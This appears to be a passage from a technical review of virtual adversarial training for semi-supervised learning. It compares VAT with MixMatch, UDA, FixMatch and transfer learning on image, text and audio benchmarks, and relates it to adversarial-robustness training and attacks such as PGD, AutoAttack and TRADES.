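VAT's error on MNIST with 100 labels fell from 2.33% in 2015 to 1.36% in 2017, after the switch to a deeper network with noisy hidden units. On SVHN, a fully connected network trained on shrunken images in 2015 had an error of 24.63% with VAT and 43.21% without it, while the convolutional network of 2017 reached 6.83% with VAT. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of perturbation direction, and the images were at most 32 pixels wide, so the size of VAT's advantage over RPT may not carry over to later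 networks or large photographs. Tuning in the few-label runs used 1,000 validation labels, ten times as many as the training labels in the smallest MNIST test, a practice criticised in later re-tests.

### More power iterations

One power iteration made the trained network much smoother in its worst direction than none (RPT), but further iterations added almost nothing. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and the larger network, test error was 14.18% (±0.38) with one iteration, 14.19% (±0.16) with two and 14.25% (±0.18) with four. Three runs per setting are too few to rule out a difference of up to about half a percentage point.

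The low rank of *H* could explain this result without the large gap between λ₁ and λ₂ that Miyato and colleagues inferred from it. Multiplying the random starting vector by *H* once removes everything outside the few sensitive directions. Suppose *H* has only two non-zero eigenvalues, 1 and 0.5, and the starting vector has equal components along both. In 784 dimensions, a random direction gives on average about 0.2% of the largest possible penalty. One iteration raises this to 90%, and a second raises it to 97%. One iteration can therefore be nearly optimal even when λ₁ is only twice λ₂.

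*Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), which searches for worst-case image transformations instead of pixel changes, relies on this result and uses one iteration. Shinoda (2017), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks and Virtual Adversarial Training*, tried one to five iterations on MNIST, with five runs per setting. Three iterations may have been slightly better than one for VAT, but the variation between runs was too large to tell, and the runs stopped after 25 epochs, before training had converged.

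### Is the advantage only a less noisy gradient?

RPT might do worse because its gradient is noisier. Miyato and colleagues measured this noise as the standard deviation of the penalty's gradient over random batches and directions, divided by the length of the average gradient. On MNIST, it was up to three times as large for RPT as for VAT.

Averaging nine independent draws cuts the standard deviation to a third, so Miyato et al. trained RPT with nine random directions per image, averaged the nine gradients and tuned α to 7. Early in training, RPT's gradient was then no noisier than VAT's. RPT still had the higher error and was less robust to virtual adversarial perturbations, even though it needed ten backpropagations per step and VAT needed only three. Lower gradient noise therefore doesn't fully explain VAT's advantage. They credit the maximum in VAT's objective, which always smooths the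 model where it is currently most sensitive.

The distance each method moves along the sensitive direction probably matters too. Both used ε = 2 in this test. In 784 dimensions, a random step of length 2 typically moves only about 0.07 along any particular direction, while VAT moves the full 2 along the sensitive one. Tuning α doesn't increase that distance. A larger ε would, but the test did not include one. In the fully labelled MNIST test of 2015, the search covered ε from 5 to 15 for random perturbations and from 1 to 3 for VAT, so 2 was probably too small for RPT. The test at ε = 2 is therefore good evidence against the noise explanation, but weaker evidence that no version of RPT could match VAT.

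### When ε is too large

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues compared the error at different values of ε with the altered images each value produced. When ε was small, people could hardly tell the altered images from the originals. At the best value for CIFAR-10, the altered images were "on the verge of total corruption". Performance got worse at larger values. The altered images no longer resembled natural ones, so the penalty was smoothing the model over inputs it would never receive. A large enough step can also move an image into another class's cluster, and the penalty then trains the model to treat the two classes alike.

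The best ε varied with the dataset and with augmentation. The official VAT code, *vat tf*, uses ε = 10 for CIFAR-10 without augmentation and 8 with it, and ε = 2.5 for SVHN without augmentation and 3.5 with it. The CIFAR-10 values apply to whitened images (rescaled to remove correlations between pixels), so they don't measure distances between the original images.

There is also no simple rule for how the perturbation size ε should change with the number of labels. On MNIST in 2015, Miyato and colleagues searched between 0.2 and 0.4 for 100 labels, and between 1.5 and 2.5 for larger label sets. Shinoda instead used larger values for fewer labels, with 5 for 50 or 100 labels and 2.5 for 1,000.

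### Augmentation and entropy minimisation

Mild augmentation (small random shifts and, for CIFAR-10, mirroring) lowered VAT's error further, and entropy minimisation lowered it again. The table compares these results with those of the Π model, a consistency method that penalises differences between the predictions for two randomly altered copies of an image.

| Method | CIFAR-10, no augmentation | CIFAR-10, augmented | SVHN, no augmentation | SVHN, augmented |
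|---|---|---|---|---|
| Π model | 16.55% | 12.36% | 5.43% | 4.82% |
| VAT | 14.18% | 11.36% | 5.77% | 5.42% |
| VAT with entropy minimisation | 13.15% | 10.55% | 4.28% | 3.86% |

These runs used the larger network, with 4,000 labels for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for SVHN. The paper's appendix describes all the convolutional results as trained with augmentation, which contradicts the table headings. The headings are probably right, because the published code has separate commands for training with and without augmentation.

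On SVHN, VAT without the entropy term performed worse than the Π model. Adding the entropy term improved results by about 1.5 points on SVHN and about 1 point on CIFAR-10, with or without augmentation. No run used the entropy term alone, so it is unclear how much of the combined result is due to VAT.

Miyato and colleagues concluded that the effects of VAT and augmentation overlap little, so the two work well together. The table shows that adding augmentation to VAT lowered the error on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 to 2.8 points. It does not show whether adding VAT to augmentation helps, because no run with few labels used augmentation without VAT. In the fully labelled CIFAR-10 test, where every run used augmentation, VAT lowered the error by 0.86 points.

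### Five labels per class

Ladder networks had already achieved a lower error than VAT on MNIST. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks* (2015) reported an error of 1.06% (±0.37) with 100 labels and 1.62% (±0.65) with 50. A ladder network adds random noise to the input and to every hidden layer, and trains a decoder to reconstruct the clean values while the network also learns to classify. Its designers tuned it on 10,000 labelled images, and acknowledged that this would be impossible with only 100 labels.

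Shinoda, Worrall and Brostow (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Ladder Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, combined VAT with ladder networks either by adding VAT's penalty to the ladder network's objective or by adding virtual adversarial perturbations to the noise that the decoder has to remove. They ran each version ten times on MNIST with 50 labels, five per class, using different labelled images and starting weights each time.

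| Model | 50 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | 5.38% (±2.92) | 2.14% (±0.64) | 1.11% (±0.05) |
| Ladder network, their own run | 1.86% (±0.43) | 1.45% (±0.36) | 1.10% (±0.05) |
| Ladder with VAT penalty on the input | 2.42% (±1.05) | 1.65% (±0.12) | 1.28% (±0.07) |
| Ladder with adversarial noise in every layer | 1.42% (±0.12) | 1.25% (±0.06) | 1.51% (±0.06) |

The best combination reached 1.42%, against the 1.62% published for the ladder network, but this 0.2-point gap is small next to the published spread of 0.65. The comparison with the paper's own ladder run is more convincing, because the gap is about three times its standard error. However, that run used the same reconstruction weights as the combined model with adversarial noise, and Shinoda describes the tuning as very approximate. The tuning consisted of two rounds of automatic search, scored after a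 tenth of the full training time.

The combination's consistency across runs is probably the more useful finding. With so few labels, the result depends heavily on which images are labelled, and VAT's error varied by almost three points between runs. Adding VAT's penalty to the ladder network made its results worse and less stable, while using the same perturbations as noise improved them. With 1,000 labels, the plain ladder network and VAT both beat the combination. The combination also took more than twice as long per epoch as the ladder network.

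Later work also moved the perturbation inside the network. *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that VAT's very small shift of the input hinders the search for more harmful examples, so it searches in a latent space (a compressed internal representation) instead. *Advancing Real-World Parking Slot Detection with Large-Scale Dataset and Semi-Supervised Baseline* (2025) still uses VAT's direction rather than random noise, but applies it to a network's internal features. It computes the direction from either a teacher or a student copy of the network, because the student often gives a better direction early in training.

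## Independent re-tests and the comparison with data augmentation

Miyato and colleagues compared VAT with the Π model by quoting the Π model's published scores, which came from different training code. In 2018, Oliver and colleagues compared the methods under the same conditions. They trained every method on a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and 1.5 million weights, chosen because it was a standard network not designed for any particular method. They ran an automatic search of 1,000 trials to tune the settings for each method, and used the same number of trials for a baseline trained only on the labelled points. They then simplified the best settings by hand into a mostly shared set.

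| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled points only | 20.26% (±0.38) | 12.83% (±0.47) |
| Pseudo-labels | 17.78% (±0.57) | 7.62% (±0.29) |
| Π model | 16.37% (±0.63) | 7.19% (±0.27) |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% (±0.28) | 5.65% (±0.47) |
| VAT | 13.86% (±0.27) | 5.63% (±0.20) |
| VAT with entropy minimisation | 13.13% (±0.39) | 5.35% (±0.19) |

Mean Teacher is a consistency method whose target comes from a running average of the network's recent weights. VAT with entropy minimisation had the lowest error on both datasets. VAT alone cut the error of labelled-only training by about a third on CIFAR-10 and by more than half on SVHN. It also beat the Π model on SVHN, reversing the earlier ranking. VAT's CIFAR-10 error is higher than the 11.36% that Miyato and colleagues reported, probably in part because their network had about twice as many weights.

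Unlabelled points appeared to help less in the re-test than earlier papers had suggested. An earlier paper on the Π model had reported that they cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 34.85% to 12.36%, while Oliver and colleagues measured a fall from 20.26% to 16.37%. Much of the earlier gain came from a weak labelled-only baseline. Two earlier papers that supposedly used the same network had published labelled-only errors up to 15 points apart. VAT's original few-label tests on photographs had no labelled-only baseline.

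### Alternatives that use no unlabelled points

Oliver and colleagues then tested how well a network could classify CIFAR-10 using the 4,000 labels and no unlabelled images. They first tried transfer learning, training the same Wide ResNet on ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10's size and then continuing to train it on the 4,000 labelled images. The error was 12.09%, lower than that of any semi-supervised method in the table, even though they had not tuned any settings for transfer.

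ImageNet shares many classes with CIFAR-10, so transfer between them is close to a best case. When the researchers removed the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled a CIFAR-10 class, the error rose to 12.91%, about level with VAT plus entropy minimisation. Transfer from ImageNet to the house numbers of SVHN didn't give convincing results, and VAT remained the better option there. The advantage of transfer therefore depends on having a large labelled dataset of similar images.

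The second alternative was a better model trained only on labelled data. They used a much larger network with "shake-shake" regularisation, which blends the network's parallel branches in random proportions during training, and blanked out a random square of each training image. This model averaged 13.4% over five runs, between the two VAT scores. The comparison isn't fair, since VAT was used on a smaller network and might have improved the larger one too. But it does show that the choice of network and ordinary regularisation can matter as much as the choice of semi-supervised method.

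### Too few labels to choose a method

Users of VAT have to choose ε, normally by comparing errors on a validation set of labelled examples held back from training. Oliver and colleagues followed common practice and tuned on 5,000 validation images for CIFAR-10 and 7,325 for SVHN. The SVHN validation set has over seven times as many labels as the 1,000 used for training, and someone who really had all 8,325 would train on most of them.

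They estimated how large a validation set has to be with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent yes-or-no outcomes can stray from its true value:

P(estimate within *p* of the true error) > 1 − 2exp(−2*np*²).

Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 images. That figure comes from an inequality that holds for any error rate, so it is pessimistic. If the true error is about 14%, the usual normal approximation gives about 4,600 images, which is still more than the 4,000 training labels.

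They also tested this by evaluating the trained SVHN models on ten random validation sets of each size. They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 validation images, as many as there were training labels, but not with 100. With 100 images, the standard error for a model with VAT's 5.6% error is about 2.3 points, which is larger than the 1.6-point difference between VAT and the Π model.

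Two models tested on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, so the difference between their errors may be easier to measure than either error alone. Oliver and colleagues therefore also measured each method's difference from the Π model. At realistic validation-set sizes, the spread in these differences was still larger than the gaps between methods. The VAT scores in the table are thus what a well-tuned VAT can reach, and a user with few labels will probably do somewhat worse.

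### Down to 25 labels per class

Most of these tests used hundreds of labels per class. *MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) used as few as 250 labels in total, or 25 per class. Three of the researchers had also worked on the 2018 re-test. The team kept the same network, retuned each older method, and averaged over five different choices of labelled images.

| CIFAR-10 labels | Π model | Mean Teacher | VAT | MixMatch |
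|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.02% | 47.32% | 36.03% | 11.08% |
| 500 | 41.82% | 42.01% | 26.11% | 9.65% |
| 1,000 | 31.53% | 17.32% | 18.68% | 7.75% |
| 4,000 | 17.41% | 10.36% | 11.05% | 6.24% |

VAT was the best of the older methods at 250 and 500 labels, but Mean Teacher overtook it at 1,000. On SVHN, Mean Teacher was ahead of VAT at every label count. VAT's 11.05% with 4,000 labels is 2.8 points better than in the 2018 re-test on the same network. Berthelot and colleagues had changed the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), evaluated a running average of the weights, and tuned VAT again.

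MixMatch's error was less than half of VAT's at every label count except 4,000, where it was 44% lower. MixMatch randomly shifts and mirrors each unlabelled image in two ways, averages the model's two predictions and sharpens the average into a more confident guessed label. It then applies MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportion. Without MixUp, MixMatch's error at 250 labels rose from 11.80% to 39.11%, slightly higher than VAT's. Guessing labels from mildly altered images was therefore no better than VAT, and most of the improvement required MixUp's stronger alteration of the input.

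MixMatch also outperformed VAT in a practical application, learning from private data. In this set-up, models trained on private labelled data label a few public images, and a student model learns from those and from unlabelled public images. Each label reveals a little about the private data. The previous best result on SVHN used VAT and reached 91.6% accuracy at a privacy loss of 4.96, where lower is more private. MixMatch reached 95.21% at a privacy loss of 0.97.

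### Strong augmentation

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, kept the form of VAT's objective but altered the images differently. Both VAT and their method, UDA, treat the model's prediction on an unlabelled image as a fixed target and penalise a different prediction on an altered copy. UDA makes the copy with RandAugment, which applies random operations from a list of 15, including rotation, shearing, colour changes, colour inversion and blanking out a patch. The copy can look very different from the original, but a person would still give it the same label. UDA also sharpens the target and skips images on which the model is less than 80% confident.

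Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, simplified this further. One step on an unlabelled image goes as follows.

1. Shift and perhaps mirror the image, and run the model on the result.
2. If the model gives some class a probability of at least 0.95, take that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise skip the image.
3. Distort the original image strongly, with RandAugment or a similar scheme followed by a blanked-out patch.
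4. Train the model to give the pseudo-label for the distorted image.

Few predictions pass the threshold early in training, but more pass as the model improves, so the penalty grows without a schedule like the one in the 2018 re-test.

The next table shows the errors on the same network. Sohn and colleagues ran every method except VAT. The VAT results come from Berthelot and colleagues, who did not run it with 40 labels.

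| Method | CIFAR-10, 40 labels | CIFAR-10, 250 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 250 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled points only, RandAugment | 64.01% | 39.12% | 12.74% | 22.48% |
| VAT | – | 36.03% | 11.05% | 8.41% |
| MixMatch | 47.54% | 11.05% | 6.42% | 3.98% |
| UDA | 29.05% | 8.82% | 4.88% | 5.69% |
| FixMatch, RandAugment | 13.81% | 5.07% | 4.26% | 2.48% |

Xie and colleagues reported better figures for UDA in their own code, 5.43% with 250 CIFAR-10 labels and 4.32% with 4,000.

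The first row is the most damaging for VAT. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, VAT trained on about 50,000 unlabelled images, but its error was only three points lower than that of a model trained on the labelled images alone with strong augmentation. With 4,000 labels the difference was 1.7 points. On SVHN, VAT kept a large advantage. The two rows differ in more than the method, because Sohn and colleagues used a newer training recipe and the VAT runs had only mild augmentation. The recipe can greatly affect the results. Mean Teacher's error with 250 CIFAR-10 labels was 47.32% in Berthelot and colleagues' code and 32.32% in the FixMatch code. Sohn and colleagues also found that a weight decay ten times too large or too small could raise the error by ten points or more. The newer recipe might have improved VAT too, though hardly by enough to close its 31-point gap to FixMatch.

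Later methods kept the strong augmentation and changed the threshold. *FlexMatch* (2021) adjusts it during training, and came with TorchSSL, a shared codebase covering nine methods on five image datasets. *Boosting Semi-Supervised Learning by Exploiting All Unlabeled Data* (2023) used TorchSSL to test FullMatch, which reached errors of 5.89%, 4.64% and 3.75% on CIFAR-10 with 40, 250 and 4,000 labels. In these studies, a network of the same type trained on all 50,000 labels with mild augmentation had about 4% to 5% error, so there is little room left to distinguish methods on this benchmark.

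### How much of the gain comes from the altered copy

Xie and colleagues attributed UDA's lead over VAT essentially to the altered copies of the training examples. But UDA also sharpens its target predictions and skips some examples, so comparing the two scores isn't enough to show that the altered copies explain the lead. Two further experiments come closer to isolating their effect.

In the first, Xie and colleagues kept UDA and varied only the augmentation, with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10. With shifts and mirroring alone the error was 10.94%, close to VAT's 11.05%. Blanking out a patch reduced it to 5.43%, and RandAugment to 4.32%. UDA's other ingredients therefore gave no visible advantage over VAT without stronger augmentation. The choice of augmentation mattered much less with all 50,000 labels, where the errors were 5.36%, 4.42% and 4.23%.

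In the second, Sohn and colleagues replaced FixMatch's strong augmentation with VAT's perturbation and lowered the confidence threshold to 0.5. With 250 labels the error was 32.26% (±2.24), compared with 36.03% (±2.82) for VAT alone and 5.07% for ordinary FixMatch. The rest of FixMatch thus reduced VAT's error by about four points, and using strong augmentation instead of VAT's perturbation reduced it by about another 27. With weak augmentation for both copies, FixMatch did worse still, and its accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to guessing.

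Strong augmentation therefore outperforms VAT, although one might expect the reverse from VAT's earlier win over RPT. Searching for the worst direction works better than adding random noise of the same kind, but it can't make up for using the wrong kind of perturbation.

### Why a colour change helps more than a small pixel change

Xie and colleagues give three reasons why good augmentations work better than noise. They keep the true class, they change the image a lot while noise only makes local changes, and they add knowledge that the task needs. For example, changing the colours of a car in a training picture teaches the model that colour doesn't decide whether something is a car. VAT's perturbation carries no such information, and it often contains fine-grained patterns that real photographs don't have.

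They make the second reason precise with a graph in which two images are linked if the augmentation can turn one into the other. As under the cluster assumption, one label is enough for each connected group, so what matters is how many separate groups the links leave. If a random labelled image falls in group *i* with probability *P*ᵢ, then with *m* labels the chance that a new image belongs to a group without any label is

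Σ *P*ᵢ(1 − *P*ᵢ)ᵐ.

Suppose weak perturbations leave 1,000 equally large groups of images, 100 for each CIFAR-10 class. With 250 labels, 78% of new images fall in a group that has no label, and with 4,000 labels only 1.8% do. If a richer augmentation joins these into 100 groups, the share with 250 labels drops to 8%. This would explain why VAT is far behind with 250 labels and much closer with 4,000.

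The calculation is idealised because it assumes that labels spread perfectly along every link and that no link joins two classes. An augmentation that linked cats to dogs would spread wrong labels just as efficiently. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that more diverse augmentation is more likely to change the true class, and for their text tasks they tuned the balance between diversity and preserving the class.

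### VAT's reply

VAT's defenders can answer that a person has to choose augmentations for each task, and a table of blood tests can't be rotated or recoloured. For text, Xie and colleagues made paraphrases by translating sentences from English into French and back, which takes a good translation system. Berthelot and colleagues list the reliance on task-specific augmentation as a drawback of earlier consistency methods and credit VAT with avoiding it. Sohn and colleagues note that using FixMatch outside vision requires a new augmentation strategy, so they tried VAT inside FixMatch.

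In the same experiment, Sohn and colleagues also tried blending pairs of input images in place of strong augmentation. Like VAT, blending needs no knowledge of photographs, but its error was 10.99%, compared with 32.26% for VAT's perturbation. A lack of task knowledge therefore can't fully explain VAT's poor score. It may matter more that blending makes large changes that depend on other real images, while VAT's changes stay close to one image.

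VAT and data augmentation can also be combined, as Miyato and colleagues did with mild augmentation. The FixMatch experiment replaced strong augmentation with VAT, so it did not test whether adding VAT to strong augmentation helps. The case for trying VAT is strongest on data with no known good augmentations.

### Adversarial points as a form of augmentation

When labels are plentiful, adversarial examples can serve as data augmentation. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) introduced AdvProp, which trains on ordinary ImageNet images and on adversarially altered copies with their true labels. Earlier attempts to mix the two on large datasets had tended to lower clean accuracy.

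AdvProp's main change is to give adversarial pictures their own batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch. Clean and adversarial pictures produce different means and variances, so a shared layer would fit neither group well. The two groups share all other weights, and at test time the network uses only the normalisation layers for clean pictures. AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, by 0.7 points, and larger networks benefited more than small ones.

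This suggests that adversarial training harms clean accuracy partly because it mixes clean and adversarial pictures in the same statistics, and that a model can learn something useful from adversarial pictures when the two are kept separate. The same problem could affect VAT, which also passes altered copies through the network. But AdvProp had a true label for every picture, so its gain is weak evidence of how VAT performs with few labels.

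### Pretrained networks, text and audio

*USB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) moved the comparison from randomly initialised networks to pretrained transformers. It covers 15 classification tasks, five each in images, text and audio. It leaves out CIFAR-10 and SVHN because the best methods already matched fully supervised training on them.

On CIFAR-100, with four labels for each of the 100 classes, VAT barely learned anything when the network started from random weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that so few labels couldn't guide the unlabelled points into the right clusters. With a pretrained network, VAT's error was 21.29%, but pretraining also made the labelled-only baseline much stronger. Fine-tuning on the 400 labels alone gave an error of 26.08%, while FixMatch on a network trained from scratch with the same number of labels had an error of 48.85% in Sohn and colleagues' tests.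 The networks differ, but the gap supports the 2018 finding that transfer can help more than unlabelled points.

*RealMix* (Nair, Fuentes Alonso and Beltramelli, 2019) reported that both its own method and MixMatch beat transfer learning on CIFAR-10. Combining RealMix with transfer learning, by starting from an ImageNet-trained network, reduced its error with 250 labels from 9.79% to 8.48%.

The following table gives a sample of USB's results, with FixMatch for comparison.

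| Task and number of labels | Labelled points only | VAT | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 200 | 35.63% | 31.61% | 30.45% |
| Satellite images, 40 | 16.90% | 9.30% | 6.41% |
| STL-10 photographs, 20 | 47.02% | 52.03% | 42.06% |
| Bird species, 5,959 | 41.55% | 39.00% | 31.74% |
| Film reviews, 20 | 20.63% | 32.59% | 8.20% |
| Question topics, 2,000 | 33.56% | 31.53% | 30.76% |
| Music genres, 100 | 52.16% | 79.51% | 36.04% |
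| Spoken keywords, 50 | 6.80% | 2.18% | 4.84% |

Of the 12 methods that Wang and colleagues tested on images, text and audio, VAT ranked 11th, eighth and ninth respectively. It did slightly better on images than its rank implies. It had a lower error than training on labelled data alone in eight of the nine image settings, and on CIFAR-100 it was within two points of FixMatch, a far smaller gap than on networks trained from scratch.

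VAT's reliability is the bigger concern. It did worse than training on the labelled points alone in eight of 28 settings (one of nine for images, three of ten for text and four of nine for audio), while FixMatch did so in only one. Some of VAT's losses were large, such as 12 points on film reviews with 20 labels and 27 points on music genres with 100. A user with so few labels would also struggle to notice these losses, for the reason Oliver and colleagues gave.

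The evaluation was generous to every method. The text and audio tasks had validation sets of 400 to 50,000 labelled examples. The image tasks had no validation set, and Wang and colleagues reported the best test score from any point in training.

VAT's gains depended on the pretrained network. On the satellite images with 20 labels, VAT had an error of 40.63% with a different vision transformer, compared with 44.32% for training on the labelled points alone and 17.19% for FixMatch. With a stronger language model, VAT was slightly worse than the labelled-only baseline on restaurant reviews at both label counts.

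The spoken keywords are the exception. VAT had the lowest error of all the methods on this task, and its 2.18% with 50 labels was about as good as the 2.12% from training on every label. When the researchers replaced the pretrained audio network, VAT's error with 50 labels was 2.27%, while FixMatch's rose to 11.63% and the next best method's was 5.85%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the raw sound wave, which both networks take as input, contains noise that hurts semi-supervised training. Even so, penalising changes in the model's predictions under small worst-case changes to the wave worked better on this task than any of the hand-designed augmentations.

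VAT still appears in newer systems, including the 2025 parking-slot detector and CPDA, but as one training term among several.

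## Attack tests: comparison with standard adversarial training

The results so far measure error on clean images. "Virtual Adversarial Training: A Regularization Method for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning" (2017), from the group that introduced VAT, also includes a small test on altered images. Two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with VAT and one without, were each used to generate virtual adversarial examples from the same pictures. Both networks then classified both sets at a range of perturbation sizes. At sizes where a person could still recognise the pictures, the VAT-trained network made far fewer mistakes on either set. At larger sizes, the VAT-trained network changed its answers, while the ordinary network often kept the original class for pictures that had become unrecognisable.

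We can learn little from this about robustness to a determined attacker. The altered images came from VAT's own search, so the VAT network had been trained on exactly that kind of change. The search takes one gradient step and doesn't use the true label. As Kim and colleagues pointed out, it also moves a point away from the decision boundary about half the time, so many of these "attacks" probably made the right answer more likely. In half of the comparisons, the altered images came from the other network, which is a weaker test than attacking a network through its own gradients.

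### How attacks became stronger

A PGD attack on a picture works as follows.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the picture.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss against the true label.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved further than ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then restart from other random points.

An image counts as robust only if no step of any restart produces a mistake, so extra restarts can only lower the measured robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues tuned such an attack against their own best CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255, the perturbation size used in all CIFAR-10 tests below unless stated otherwise. Robust accuracy was 63.4% with 20 small steps and 62.5% with 40 larger ones. Going from 2 restarts to 20 lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the attack seemed close to its limit.

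A different attack can still find many more mistakes. Uesato and colleagues attacked their largest model, which scored 63.65% against 20 gradient steps, 61.10% against 200 steps with 20 restarts, and 56.30% against an attack called MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted runs a separate search towards each of the nine wrong classes, with 200 steps and 20 restarts each time, for a total of 36,000 gradient steps per picture. An ordinary attack moves the picture towards whichever wrong class looks closest at each step, and can get stuck even if another class is within reach.

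The choice of attack also changes comparisons between methods. One of the team's models, trained with 200,000 extra unlabelled images, beat a supervised model with the same architecture by 5.07 points against a 20-step attack, but by 0.77 points against the MultiTargeted attack.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which made strong tests routine. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The settings are fixed in advance, so researchers can't weaken the test of their own defence by choosing them badly. A picture has to survive all four attacks. If two attacks each break 50 pictures out of 100, and 40 of those pictures are broken by both, only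 40 pictures survive both attacks. Croce and Hein also found that some of the attacks failed badly on some classifiers, but at least one of the four always worked well.

By 2022, RobustBench had scored more than 120 defences with AutoAttack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). But AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble, so it doesn't replace an attack designed for a particular defence. A 2019 checklist by Carlini and others, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), includes such adaptive attacks, diverse attacks and a check that each attack has converged.

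### Training on one-step perturbations

Zhai and colleagues came closest to testing the published form of VAT against PGD. Their method trains on perturbed images, using the true label as the target for labelled images and the currently predicted class for unlabelled ones. The one-step version is nearly the same as VAT. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 under a seven-step attack, with some of the 50,000 training images labelled and the rest unlabelled.

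| Training | Clean, 5,000 labels | Robust, 5,000 labels | Clean, 10,000 labels | Robust, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, labelled images only | 60.57% | 30.54% | 73.79% | 37.48% |
| Seven search steps, with unlabelled images | 60.46% | 33.54% | 73.35% | 42.48% |
| One search step, with unlabelled images | 67.14% | 0.12% | 78.64% | 2.27% |

The one-step models misclassified nearly every attacked image, even though a seven-step attack is mild by later standards. This may be partly because their training perturbations were too small. The only step size listed is 2/255, and if the one-step runs also used it, their training perturbations were a quarter the size of the attacker's. VAT as published would probably do no better, because it also uses one step and computes its labelled loss only on unaltered images.

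One-step training also fails when every image has a label. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) trained an 18-layer network on all of CIFAR-10 with several methods. Training on images altered by the one-step fast gradient sign method gave a robust accuracy of 0.01% under PGD, while training on PGD images gave 45.80%. The one-step network did withstand random noise much better than an ordinarily trained network, resisting 88.9% of random perturbations at the lowest noise level, compared with 49.8%.

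The failure doesn't always occur. The same researchers tried a variant of one-step training that gives less weight to high-loss images. It reached 42.6% under PGD in one of four combinations of network and dataset, and about 0% in the other three.

A model can learn to pass a one-step test without becoming safer. Suppose a model classifies a picture correctly while its score is positive, and moving the picture a distance *r* in some direction (0 ≤ *r* ≤ 1) gives a score of 1 − 6*r* + 6*r*². At *r* = 0 the score is 1 and falling steeply, so a one-step attack moves the full distance to *r* = 1, where the score is 1 again and the attack fails. An attack that moves 0.25 at a time lowers the score to −0.125 after one step and −0.5 after two, so it succeeds.

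One-step training penalises mistakes only at the end of the step. The model can reach an equally low training loss by keeping its score flat over the whole distance or by bending it as in the example. VAT has the same risk because it chooses its direction from the curvature a millionth of a unit from the original point, then moves the full distance ε.

### From VAT's penalty to TRADES

Replacing VAT's single step with a multi-step search gives the penalty in TRADES, the supervised training method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019 along with their split of robust error. For a labelled input *x*, the TRADES loss is

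ordinary loss at *x* + β × the largest value of KL( *p*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x* + *r*) ),

where *r* ranges over all changes that move no pixel by more than ε. The second term is VAT's smoothness penalty with a different norm. Carmon and colleagues point out that the TRADES paper writes the two predictions in the opposite order, but its published code uses VAT's order. The search for *r* starts from a random point, because the gradient is zero at *x*, and then takes ten steps. The usual weight is β = 6.

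Uesato and colleagues put the same penalty on unlabelled images. The main differences between the three objectives are these:

| | VAT | TRADES | Uesato and colleagues, moving target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Euclidean | maximum | maximum |
| Search | one step | ten steps | ten steps |
| Target | current prediction, constant in the gradient | current prediction, not constant in the gradient | current prediction, constant in the gradient |
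| Labelled loss | ordinary | ordinary | adversarial, against the true label |
| Unlabelled images | yes | no | yes |

The choice of norm probably matters least. Uesato and colleagues repeated a shorter version of their experiment with Euclidean perturbations of length 0.87, using 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy was 32.7% with the labelled images alone, 55.2% with the unlabelled images added and 53.9% when all the images had labels.

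The search used by Uesato and colleagues also avoids moving away from the decision boundary, which VAT's search can do. They treat the predicted class as the true label and look for a point where the model predicts a different class. This worked better in their experiments, although they still train on the KL divergence.

The two 2019 groups got different results when they did not hold the target constant. When Uesato and colleagues let the gradient flow through the target on unlabelled images, the model learned to give every class the same probability on those images, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance. Carmon and colleagues tried both versions and saw no difference. The number of labels may explain the disagreement. Uesato and colleagues did most of their work with 4,000 labels, while Carmon and colleagues had 50,000 and filled half of each batch with labelled images. The labelled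 loss rules out constant predictions, and it was much stronger in Carmon and colleagues' experiments.

### Two direct comparisons with VAT

Uesato and colleagues compared their methods with a version of VAT adapted to the maximum norm. This version replaces the power iteration with one fast gradient sign step of size ε. On CIFAR-10 they used 4,000 labelled and up to 32,000 unlabelled images, and tested the models with a 20-step attack. With all the unlabelled images, the ten-step penalty raised robust accuracy 12.9 points above the best training on labels alone and 6.4 points above the adapted VAT.

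On SVHN with 1,000 labels, the ten-step penalty beat label-only training by 16.9 points but VAT by only 1.6. The perturbation size there was 0.01, about a third of that on CIFAR-10. A network is closer to linear over a short distance, so a single step probably finds a change nearly as harmful as ten steps do.

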